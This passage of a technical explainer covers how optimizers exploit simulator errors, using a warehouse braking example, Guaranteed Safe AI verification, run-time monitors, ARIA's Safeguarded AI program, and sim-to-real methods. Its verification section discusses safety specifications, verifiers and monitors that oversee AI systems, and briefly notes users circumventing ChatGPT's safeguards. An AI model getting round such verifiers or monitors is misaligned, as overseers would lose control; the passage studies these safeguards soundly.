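$$A:\quad 0.5\le v\le 2,\quad m\le 500,\quad \tau\ge 120,\quad \text{floor dry and level}$$

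$$G:\quad \left|d_{\text{real}}-\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}\right|\le 0.03\ \text{ in at least 95\% of stops.}$$

Here $v$ is the speed in meters per second, $m$ the load in kilograms, $\tau$ the time since the last stop in seconds, and $d_{\text{real}}$ the real stopping distance in meters. The contract is that $A$ implies $G$, so the engineers have promised nothing if the vehicle goes faster than 2 m/s.

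The record covers only 60 past tests, but the contract applies to future stops. If 57 of the 60 stops ended within 3 cm, the true share could plausibly be as low as 88%. A careful engineer would therefore promise a share below the observed 95% or a margin wider than 3 cm.

A program can check the speed, the load and the time between stops, but not whether the floor is wet or sloped, because the formula has no variable for either. Somebody has to keep the vehicle off wet floors or fit a sensor that can detect them.

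Contracts are most useful where two components meet. Suppose the planners state that their policies will drive at up to 4 m/s and leave at least 20 seconds between stops. All behavior within those limits must satisfy the brake model's assumptions, and a program can detect that some of that behavior doesn't, so the two teams learn of the conflict before the search begins. The Ariane 5 project had no such contract to check its new trajectory against.

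The planners could resolve the conflict with a limiter that reduces any command above 2 m/s. Unlike clipping the formula's input, this changes how fast the vehicle drives, so the prediction matches the movement. The same limiter has to run on the real vehicle.

### When separate limits miss a bad combination

Suppose the engineers run more tests, at up to 4 m/s with cool brakes and at up to 2 m/s with brakes heated to 200 °C. Every test stop fits within the 25 cm of spare room the vehicle has at each stop line. The engineers then extend the contract to declare a maximum speed of 4 m/s and a maximum brake temperature of 200 °C.

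Together, these two accurate limits permit fast stops with hot brakes, which nobody tested. If friction falls from 0.6 to 0.4 at 200 °C and the formula still uses 0.6, the vehicle overshoots its predicted stopping point by these distances:

| Speed | Cool brakes | Brakes at 200 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0 cm | 17 cm |
| 4 m/s | 0 cm | 68 cm |

A search for the most pallets per hour will probably find the bottom right corner, because frequent fast stops save time and also heat the brakes.

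The contract needs a condition on speed and temperature together. With $\mu(T)$ for the friction coefficient at temperature $T$, it is

$$\frac{v^2}{2g}\left(\frac{1}{\mu(T)}-\frac{1}{0.6}\right)\le 0.25.$$

At 200 °C, this allows speeds up to about 2.4 m/s. If friction falls steadily from 0.6 at 100 °C to 0.4 at 200 °C, driving at 4 m/s is acceptable up to about 147 °C. The engineers could instead keep separate limits and tighten one of them, for instance by capping speed at 2.4 m/s at all temperatures. That is simple and safe, but it rules out fast driving with cool brakes, which works.

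FMI's minimum and maximum fields can't express this inequality. If the model tracks brake temperature, its builders can write the inequality into the model's code and have it return a discard status when a call violates it. Other standards have the same gap. The OPC Foundation's *7.11.2.2 Object Description*, part of a standard for describing industrial equipment, has separate limits for temperature, humidity and pressure. The humidity limits apply only when there is no condensation, which depends on temperature as well as humidity, but this condition appears only in the text that describes the fields.

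The engineers could write the inequality only because they had worked out how heat affects friction. Without that knowledge, they could have had the program compare each call with the test log and flag any call far from every test stop. Somebody would still have had to define "far", including how many degrees of difference in temperature count as much as a difference of one meter per second in speed.

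### Verifying an AI's plans against an expert model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious version of such a contract. It combines a world model with a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects of an AI system's actions, and a *verifier*, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can examine its output instead of its reasoning.

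They grade world models by how much safety each could provide. A learned black-box simulator, such as one of Singh's surrogates for the four-legged robot, is at level 1. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human domain experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. At every level, they want the model to represent where it applies and how uncertain it is.

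Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testers can miss serious failures and can't try every situation in advance, especially since a powerful AI may create new ones. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

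They also show how a guarantee could allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe for $n$ steps according to the model. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Over 1,000 steps, this is about 90% with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 37% with $\varepsilon=0.001$. Like the per-step error in the simulation lemma, the value of $\varepsilon$ must hold in every state the policy reaches, not just those seen in ordinary operation.

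### Whether the proof only moves the problem

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson develops the objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the program was free of certain faults, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

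People who use these methods accept that a proof about a model holds only in that model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, states that its guarantees hold only in an idealized model. For example, Ariane 5's engineers might have used Ariane 4's trajectory as the world model and proved that the number for horizontal speed would never exceed its limit. The proof would have been correct, but Ariane 5 would still have failed.

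Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Every approach to safety rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

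The second reply is the weakest for a team that receives a model from someone else. A dangerous AI might rely on an accurate model that exists only inside its own neural network, where no expert can audit it. The third reply is right but limited, because the brake engineers can't state an effect of heat they never noticed.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered the critics at greater length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it never rules out anything that can happen. For a stop from 4 m/s, such a model would give only an upper limit of 2.04 m on the stopping distance. This limit holds if friction never falls below 0.4, and planning for it means braking 68 cm earlier. But on wet floors, where the brake record lists stops up to 40% longer, the vehicle could exceed even this limit.

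Ammann also proposes a *run-time monitor*, which compares the real system's behavior with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup controller when they diverge. Google DeepMind, for example, trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The engineers had trouble modeling how the ball meets the soft rubber of the paddle, so they approximated the contact with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody had proved how large the error could be, but Ammann thinks a monitor could have caught serious departures from the model.

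In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build useful models of this cautious kind for hard problems. Hatfield-Dodds liked monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. The second criticism goes too far, because a contract's guarantee depends on its assumptions, and a monitor helps to check whether those still hold.

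A monitor needs a backup that can work in the time left. When the warehouse vehicle brakes, it should slow by 5.9 m/s every second, but with hot brakes it slows by only 3.9. A monitor could detect this almost immediately, but if the vehicle began braking 1.36 m before the stop line, no backup could stop it before the line. The planners have to leave room for the backup in advance, and they need a world model to work out how much.

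Both sides agree on some of the limits. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to make chatbots safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but describes them as still hard to build.

### What happened to the British program

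Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was supposed to be the largest test of these ideas. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes an early phase in which nine teams were to develop methods for providing such guarantees.

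The program has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program thesis revised in May 2026, that £18 million moved from that work to software tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also concedes that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

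ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second phase on physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million. The existing projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end. The team for one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the field and built mathematical models of its processes. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

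Software is a sensible place to start because code is already a formal object. Earlier work for the US military research agency DARPA produced verified software components that withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But because of the move to cybersecurity, the program will provide less evidence on whether experts can model a physical system accurately enough to support a proof, which is the question a handoff raises. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and industrial processes.

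As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. A team that receives a proof from another organization also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system it is using. For example, a proof based on version 1.3 of the brake model doesn't cover a vehicle that has since been fitted with different tires.

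## Testing the model with an optimized policy

Software can detect when a search has left the range the brake engineers tested, but it can't determine how the resulting driving style will perform on a real vehicle. The planners need to find out how it performs before they accept the model for their purpose. The usual acceptance test compares the model's predictions with recorded stops that the engineers set aside. Poor results probably mean the model needs more work, but a model can do well on this test and still mislead an optimizer.

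### What recorded data leave out

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove an inequality that makes the problem precise. For every policy $\pi$ under consideration,

$$|J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)|\;\le\;\gamma\,L\,\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[W(s,a)\big].$$

Here $T$ is the real transition model and $T'$ the simulator's. $W(s,a)$ is the error of a single prediction, measured as the average distance the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. $W(s,a)$ is averaged over $d$, the states and actions in the test data. $L$ limits how sharply a policy's future score in the simulator changes between neighboring states.

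A test on recorded data measures the average error but not $\kappa$, the other factor in the guarantee. This factor must be large enough that no policy visits any combination of state and action more than $\kappa$ times as often as the data do. Suppose one recorded moment in a thousand shows braking from 4 m/s, and the new policy spends half its time doing it. Then $\kappa$ is at least 500 times as large as for a policy that drives exactly like the recorded drivers, and the guarantee is at least 500 times weaker. If the recordings contain no such braking, no finite $\kappa$ is large enough and there is no guarantee.

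Recordings can mislead even about the states they contain. Suppose the drivers braked early whenever the floor looked wet, and nobody recorded the wetness. The data would then associate early braking with longer stops, even though the wet floor caused them. A model that learns this pattern will predict the drivers' own stops well, but an optimizer using it will brake late to shorten the stop, even on wet floors. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting what usually happens next from predicting what would happen if a controller chose a particular action. An optimizer needs the second kind of prediction, and data from ordinary operation don't always contain enough information to test it.

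### Running the policy in a better reference

The planners can test the model more directly with a policy optimized in it:

1. Train a policy in the model, with the reward and horizon planned for real use, and freeze it.
2. Run it in a *reference*, which is either the real system or a simulator known to be more accurate.
3. Compare the scores and find where the two runs diverge.
4. Correct the model or restrict the search, then train a new policy and test that one.

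Yu and colleagues call the difference in scores the *exploitability gap*. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy optimized in the model, then

$$\text{exploitability gap}=J_{\text{model}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi).$$

Unlike the performance gap, this number can be positive or negative. A large positive value means that the model's predicted score is too high for the policy it helped to produce. The planners also need the *lift*, the real score of the new policy minus the real score of the current one. Suppose the model predicts 60 pallets an hour, the real vehicle delivers 52, and the current driving style delivers 50. The prediction is 8 pallets too high and the lift is 2, so the policy is an improvement even though the forecast was poor.

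Few researchers measure the gap. Yu and colleagues tabulated about forty recent works that use learned world models to train or evaluate policies, or to produce training data, and found essentially none that reported it. They counted only the metrics in their own tables, and some of the papers may report related figures in an appendix.

Policies trained in imperfect models can still be useful. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) optimized robot policies in seven learned world models and then ran them in the simulator the models imitate. The policies beat the baseline they started from on both tasks and with all three reward designs, but did worse than policies trained in the simulator itself. In a bottle-lifting task on a real robot, policies trained in two of the models completed 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the baseline.

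Because real runs are expensive, Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum set of checks for robots. The team resets a few tasks to the same starting point and tries different actions, to see whether the model predicts how the outcomes differ. The team also checks that the model correctly ranks three to five policies of clearly different strength, and runs the optimizer's highest-scoring trajectories on the robot. Yu and colleagues admit that this is much weaker than a full test. Even ten successes in ten real runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 successes in a row.

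A more accurate simulator is a cheaper and safer reference than hardware, but it can't reveal errors that it shares with the model.

### Four models of a fusion device

In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on models of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Earlier work on a tokamak called EXL-50U prompted the study. In that work, a learned model followed one run closely for 1,314 steps, and a learned controller stayed within tolerance inside such a model. But the plasma drifted off target when a learned controller took over the real machine.

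Their reference was a physics program, calibrated to one run of EXL-50U, that calculates how the plasma and the magnet currents change. They used it to produce four datasets with the same controller and the same number of runs. They varied the plasma's physical parameters in one dataset, the target plasma current in another, both in a third and neither in the last. They trained surrogates on 500 to 5,000 runs from each dataset and optimized a policy in each of the four surrogates trained on the most data. They then tested the policies in the physics program, without further training, in six runs of 400 steps (0.4 seconds) that combined three plasma-current targets with normal and altered physics.

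| What varied in the training data | Surrogate's prediction error | Runs completed | Average share of the run reached | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Current target | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

The prediction error is an average over held-out runs of all four kinds. The surrogate with the lowest error, 0.381, produced a policy that lasted 90.5% of the run on average. A surrogate with nearly twice that error produced one that lasted 99.0%. The surrogate with the highest error did produce the worst policy, but choosing the one with the lowest error would have given the second-worst policy of the four.

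Tests inside the surrogates would not have helped, because all four policies completed a run of 400 steps there. A test on more data of the same kind would not have helped either. As the dataset without variation grew from 500 to 5,000 runs, the error of the surrogate trained on it fell from 0.345 to 0.135 on new runs of that kind, but its average error on the other three kinds rose from 0.960 to 1.060. Builders who had only data without variation would have seen the error fall steadily.

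The difference between 99.0% and 90.5% comes from very few runs. The three better policies each failed one of six runs, and their averages differ only because those runs ended at steps 377, 273 and 173. Shi and colleagues trained one policy of this kind per surrogate and ran each condition once, so another round of training could change the order. The surrogates trained on varied physics also received the physical parameters as an extra input, so the results can't be attributed to the data alone. None of these policies ran on hardware. Oddly, every failure occurred under normal physics rather than altered physics. Shi and colleagues recorded when each run ended but not what went wrong, so the reason is unknown.

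Shi and colleagues also trained a policy in each surrogate with random noise added to its actions, which engineers often do to make policies more robust. These policies completed 5 of 24 runs, while those trained without noise completed 19 of 24. A different amount of noise might have worked better.

Counting completed runs would have missed much of this, since three of the policies tie at five out of six. A completed run can also be poor. A policy trained directly in the physics program completed its run at one of the current targets, but with much larger oscillations than the policies trained on the surrogates.

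### Comparing several policies at once

A team that can run several policies in the reference can check whether the model ranks them correctly. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a common measure, the correlation between simulated and real scores. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

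A value near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores tend to do better in reality. The measure ignores scale, so a model that gives every policy twice its real score has a perfect correlation. Such a model can still be used to choose between policies, but it would predict poorly how many pallets the warehouse will move.

A high correlation can also hide large errors among the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned world models on eight robot policies whose success rates in a reference simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. One model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. These underestimates are the opposite of exploitation, but they could lead a team that relied on the model to discard its best policy. The other model ranked all eight policies correctly and was never wrong by more than 7 points.

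*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a measure that penalizes each misranking in proportion to the real difference in performance between the two policies. The penalty is therefore much larger for ranking a bad policy above a good one than for swapping two nearly equal ones.

The survey also describes how to estimate a policy's real success rate by combining many simulated runs with a few real ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. The team repeats 50 of those runs on the real vehicle, from the same starting positions. The policy succeeded in 88% of the 50 in simulation but only 68% in reality. Subtracting the 20-point difference from 90% gives an estimate of 70%. The correction is valid only for the policy tested, because another policy may benefit from a different simulator error.

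Yu and colleagues consider a model's correct ranking of existing policies weaker evidence than a test with an optimized policy, because the optimized policy may reach new situations.

### Scoring a policy on fresh settings

Even without a reference, a team can test for one kind of overestimate. Nobody knows the exact friction or mass in most real systems, so teams often train a policy on several randomly drawn simulator settings. The policy may then overfit those settings.

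Suppose the friction coefficient is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 each day, and the planners train on three simulated days. The coefficient has a one-in-eight chance of being 0.6 on all three. If it is, the search will learn to brake from 4 m/s just 1.36 m before the stop line. This works on every training day, but the vehicle will overshoot on about half of new simulated days.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the average overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. Let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ under settings $\xi$, and let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be its average score over $n$ randomly drawn settings. The bias is

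$$b=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi}\hat J_n(\pi)\Big]-\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The first term is the best training score, averaged over all the settings the team might have drawn. The second is the best average score that any one policy can achieve across all possible settings. The bias is never negative, for much the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. Drawing more settings reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

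The team can estimate the bias $b$ by freezing the policy and scoring it again on freshly drawn settings. If training found the best policy for the original settings, the average drop in score equals $b$ plus the policy's average shortfall from the best possible one. Neither term can be negative, so the average drop is an upper limit on the bias.

Muratore and colleagues use a more demanding version. They draw fresh settings and train several new policies on them, starting from the policy under test. They compare the old and new policies on those settings, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. The difference measures how much the old policy loses by not having trained on those settings. If a cautious estimate of this loss exceeds a chosen limit, they start again with more settings. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes the estimate as a signal for when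 to stop training. The procedure needs a lot of computing because it trains many policies only for comparison.

Testing on fresh settings can't reveal an effect that is missing from all of them. If the simulator leaves out brake heat, the brakes stay cool in every setting, and testing on more settings won't expose a policy that depends on cool brakes. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones, which nobody can guarantee.

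Muratore and colleagues' own hardware tests probably include an example. They tested policies on a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on varied settings worked in most trials, while those trained on a single setting failed in nearly all of them. But every policy had a larger gap on the cart than on the plate. The researchers suspect the cause was the contact between the cart's badly worn plastic gear and its track, which their simulator did not model.

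### Searching for the largest disagreement

An optimized policy tests the model only in the situations it reaches. Dann and colleagues instead search for the policy on which the model and reality disagree most, and try to build the model that makes this disagreement as small as possible:

$$\min_{T'}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)\big|.$$

It isn't practical to check every policy, so they turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. An agent acts in the real system, and its reward at each step is the model's prediction error $W(s,a)$. In the warehouse, such an agent would earn a reward for every centimeter between the predicted and actual positions, and would probably learn to drive fast and brake often. Dann and colleagues prove that

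$$\max_{\pi}\big|J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\gamma\,L\,J^*_{\text{err}},$$

where $J^*_{\text{err}}$ is the largest discounted total of errors that any such agent can collect. If even the best error-seeking agent finds little, the model can't be badly wrong about any policy's score. Dann and colleagues describe the two problems as equivalent, but the theorem works in only one direction. An agent may also collect large errors that have no effect on the score, such as wrong predictions of how the shadows fall.

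A neural network called a *critic* learns to tell real transitions from the model's predictions. The program collects new data where the critic finds the largest differences, retrains the model on that data and repeats. Dann and colleagues tried this on five simulated control tasks, starting from data that contained too few examples of difficult conditions such as ground contact and joint limits. Their model had 1.55 to 2.20 times less error in those conditions than a model fitted in the usual way.

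On a pendulum task, the new method reduced the error in the difficult conditions from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076. A team that looked only at the average would have chosen the usual model. The new method had an advantage in this comparison, however, because it kept collecting data while the usual model learned only from the original data.

A further experiment made the comparison fairer by allowing both methods a million steps in the target environment. New policies then trained only inside the resulting models. Those trained in the new method's models came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained in the usual models failed on three. The "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, where a million steps are easy to run and a crash does no damage. A warehouse would not let an agent spend weeks looking for ways to make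 the brakes behave unpredictably. A team could instead run the search in a more detailed simulator and then, as Yu and colleagues suggest for such searches, try only the safe findings on hardware.

### Cheap warning signs

Some errors are visible before anyone uses the real system, most clearly when a score exceeds a known physical limit. If the vehicle's top speed is 4 m/s, it can't cover 40 meters in less than 10 seconds, so a simulated time of 9 seconds proves that something is wrong. A program can flag such scores. A score within the limit is little reassurance, because a policy that relies on the simulated brakes staying cool can score well without exceeding any limit.

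The planners can also run the policy in a second simulator that another group wrote independently, as Singh did for the four-legged robot. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) tested self-driving software in two simulators built with different technologies. Together, the simulators predicted failures in a digital twin of a small physical car better than either did alone.

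Biagiola and colleagues reported a failure only when both simulators agreed, which reduces false alarms. A team looking for model exploitation should instead investigate any policy that succeeds in the training simulator but fails in the other, though the disagreement doesn't show which simulator is wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because two groups that used the same textbook formula for stopping distance will both have left out heat.

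Changing the simulator's time step is another quick test. Simulators calculate motion in small steps, and Aljalbout and colleagues list the resulting errors among the causes of the reality gap. If halving the step lowers a policy's score sharply, the policy probably depends on those errors. Watching a few simulated runs also helps, as the researchers working with the StarCraft agents did.

### From a symptom to its cause

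When a policy fails on the real system, the way it fails can suggest which part of the simulator to examine. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues links many symptoms to causes, including these:

| Area | What the team sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The robot stops too early or too late | Wrong values for mass, friction or similar parameters |
| Dynamics | Objects slip from the gripper | Oversimplified contact between surfaces |
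| Dynamics | Performance gets worse over weeks | Wear or heat that the simulator omits |
| Sensing | The robot fails to recognize objects or gets lost | Simulated scenes that are too plain |
| Actuation | Fast movements are jerky or late | Simulated motors that respond instantly |
| Actuation | The robot jitters or sticks near zero speed | Limits of the motor electronics |
| System design | The robot freezes or slows down at times | Communication delays or lost messages |
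| System design | Real scores differ greatly from simulated ones | Rewards or resets that are impossible outside the simulator |

A symptom can have several causes. The warehouse vehicle might overshoot because the friction value is wrong, the brakes respond late, or a sensor detects the stop line late. Muratore and colleagues note that a team could test suspected parameters one at a time by training new policies with different values of each, but that this soon takes too long.

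A faster method is to feed the commands recorded during a real run into the simulator and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues call the average squared distance between them the *offline replay error*:

$$E_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. If the simulated vehicle overshoots too, the simulator has the brakes about right and the command probably came too late, which points to the sensor. If it stops at the line, the fault is in the friction value or the response of the brakes. The speeds can separate these two causes. With a late response, the difference between the real and simulated speeds appears at the start of braking and then stays roughly constant, whereas with a wrong friction value it grows throughout the stop.

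The brake engineers can then correct the model, but they should keep some real runs out of the correction to test it with. The planners also have to train and test a new policy. Once the friction value is right, the search may find another error that the previous policy did not exploit.

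## Training so that the remaining errors do less harm

Correcting the friction value leaves other errors in the brake model, but the planners can change how they train so those errors do less damage. Their main options require different things from the builders.

| Method | What the planners do | What they need from the builders | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | Fit the simulator's parameters to measurements | Adjustable parameters and recordings of varied behavior | The equations are right but the numbers are wrong |
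| Domain randomization | Vary the parameters during training | Realistic ranges, and which parameters change together | The numbers are uncertain or change from day to day |
| Uncertainty penalty | Lower the reward where the model may be wrong | Test logs or training data | Good policies exist close to the data, and more data would be hard to get |
| Learned correction | Train a network to correct the simulator | Access to the simulator's states, and real data from several policies | The equations leave something out |
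| Mixed data | Learn from real and simulated experience together | A simulator that can start from any recorded state | The real system is available, but only for short periods |

The planners could also drive slowly. Aljalbout and colleagues list this among the remedies because slow movements depend less on delays and exact dynamics. But it gives up the speed the planners were meant to achieve.

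### Fitting the simulator to the machine

*System identification* adjusts a simulator's parameters until it reproduces recorded behavior. In effect, it looks for the parameters with the smallest offline replay error.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of modeling a geared robot motor with a built-in controller. Engineers often measure such motors on a test stand at steady speeds. When the researchers did this, hard braking repeatedly damaged the stand's shaft, so they kept later tests gentler and recorded little data on hard braking near zero speed. They then attached a rigid bar to the motor, drove it through varied random motions, and fitted models so that the simulated angles matched the measured ones. On a new recording, these models had average position errors of 7.5 to 8.7 milliradians,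 compared with 14.2 for the model from the test stand.

The fitted motor model also improved walking on a real robot. A policy trained with the simulator's default motor settings traveled 1.12 meters on average and turned 109 degrees off course. One trained with the fitted model traveled 1.64 meters and turned 27 degrees. Kovalev and colleagues did not run the robot with a policy trained with the test-stand model, so the experiment does not show which way of fitting the motor model produces better walking.

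Varied motion matters because different parameter values can fit the same data. Suppose the planners measure stopping distance from the moment of the brake command and want to fit friction and delay. A friction coefficient of 0.6 with a delay of 0.05 seconds predicts 44 cm from 2 m/s, and so does a coefficient of 0.8 with a delay of 0.093 seconds. From 4 m/s, the first pair predicts 1.56 m and the second 1.39 m. If every test stop starts at 2 m/s, the planners can't tell which pair is right, and choosing the wrong one could make the vehicle overshoot by 17 cm from 4 m/s.

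Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic failure in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They trained policies for a 19 kg two-legged robot in one physics simulator and tested them in another that stood in for reality. In one test the robot carried 15 kg, and in the other it walked on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The scores are the share of ten-second segments that the robot completed without failure, averaged over three training runs.

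| Method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization with adaptation | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| System identification | 96.0% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics model | 97.3% | 98.7% |

System identification worked well for the heavy load. For the slippery floor, it estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the resulting policy failed in every segment. The fit could adjust only friction and added mass, so the friction estimate may have compensated for other differences between the two simulators. The narrowly randomized policy trained on a range of coefficients, from 0.4 to 1.2, instead of a single estimate. That range also excluded the true value, but the policy completed more than half the segments.

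The parameters that best fit the data aren't always the best for planning. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which parameters chosen for their effect on control performance did better than the most likely estimate.

### Training across a range of simulators

*Domain randomization* varies the simulator's parameters during training, so that the policy works across the whole range. If $\xi$ stands for one set of parameters and $p$ for the distribution from which the program draws them, training looks for

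$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

The result depends heavily on $p$. Suppose the real friction coefficient varies between 0.4 and 0.6 as the brakes heat up. If the planners train on values from 0.55 to 0.65, the policy can learn to brake from 4 m/s just 1.48 m before the stop line. With hot brakes, the vehicle will overshoot by 56 cm. If they train on values from 0.1 to 0.9 and punish every overshoot heavily, the policy has to allow 8.15 m to stop from that speed, and will probably crawl between the stop lines.

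Both failures occurred in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. The narrow range covered added loads up to 3 kg, and the policy trained on it collapsed backward under 15 kg. The wide range covered loads up to 20 kg and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5, so it included both test conditions. The policy trained on the wide range stayed stable, but it crouched and walked on its knees. The task required upright walking, so the researchers counted every segment as a failure.

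A policy can avoid some of this caution if it can detect which conditions it is in. The adaptive policy in the table trained on the same wide range but also inferred the current conditions from its recent movements. A warehouse vehicle could similarly measure how quickly it slows when the brakes engage. But adaptation takes time, and the vehicle may start braking too late before it has adapted.

A narrow range can also do worse than a wide one in ordinary conditions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a humanoid robot. The error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the middle set, 0.27 with the wide set and 0.35 with the narrow one. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed, so a team that checked only those would have thought the ranges didn't matter.

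### Why builders should help choose the ranges

The optimizing team can find out which ranges of simulator parameters make training difficult, but the builders know which values occur in practice. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes adapting training to the hardware of different humanoid robots. The ankle linkage of one robot, Atlas R1, tends to stick, so the researchers randomized joint friction. When they first ran the final policy on another robot, the Unitree G1, its ankles were too stiff, so they trained on rougher ground to expose the policy to more ankle angles and impacts.

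More randomization isn't always useful. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied fewer parameters than an earlier project but over wider ranges. Randomizing motor gains had no clear benefit and did not improve success on the real robot.

Builders also know which combinations of values are possible. The force needed to start a tire sliding is normally at least as large as the force needed to keep it sliding, so a simulator that draws the two friction coefficients independently will sometimes produce an impossible pair. The bicycle project avoided this by drawing the sliding coefficient first and using it as the lower limit for the other coefficient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that policies can learn the wrong lessons from implausible combinations. For the warehouse vehicle, the brake engineers could supply a curve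 of friction against temperature, with a margin of error, instead of a separate range for each.

The ranges should cover conditions that the new policy will create, such as hot brakes, even if the engineers' records don't contain them. So before the planners ask for a range, they need to tell the engineers how often the new policy might stop.

Teams have tried to automate the choice of ranges. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube, using a method that widened the ranges whenever the policy performed well on the current ones. This finds the limits of what a policy can learn to handle, but it can't show whether the real values fall within them. Other methods described by Aljalbout and colleagues estimate the ranges from real recordings.

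For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends first identifying the important parameters as accurately as practical, then randomizing those that remain uncertain. Fusion researchers likewise randomize uncertain plasma parameters around a physics model. Neither identification nor randomization helps with an effect that the simulator leaves out entirely.

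### A simple simulator that beat a detailed one

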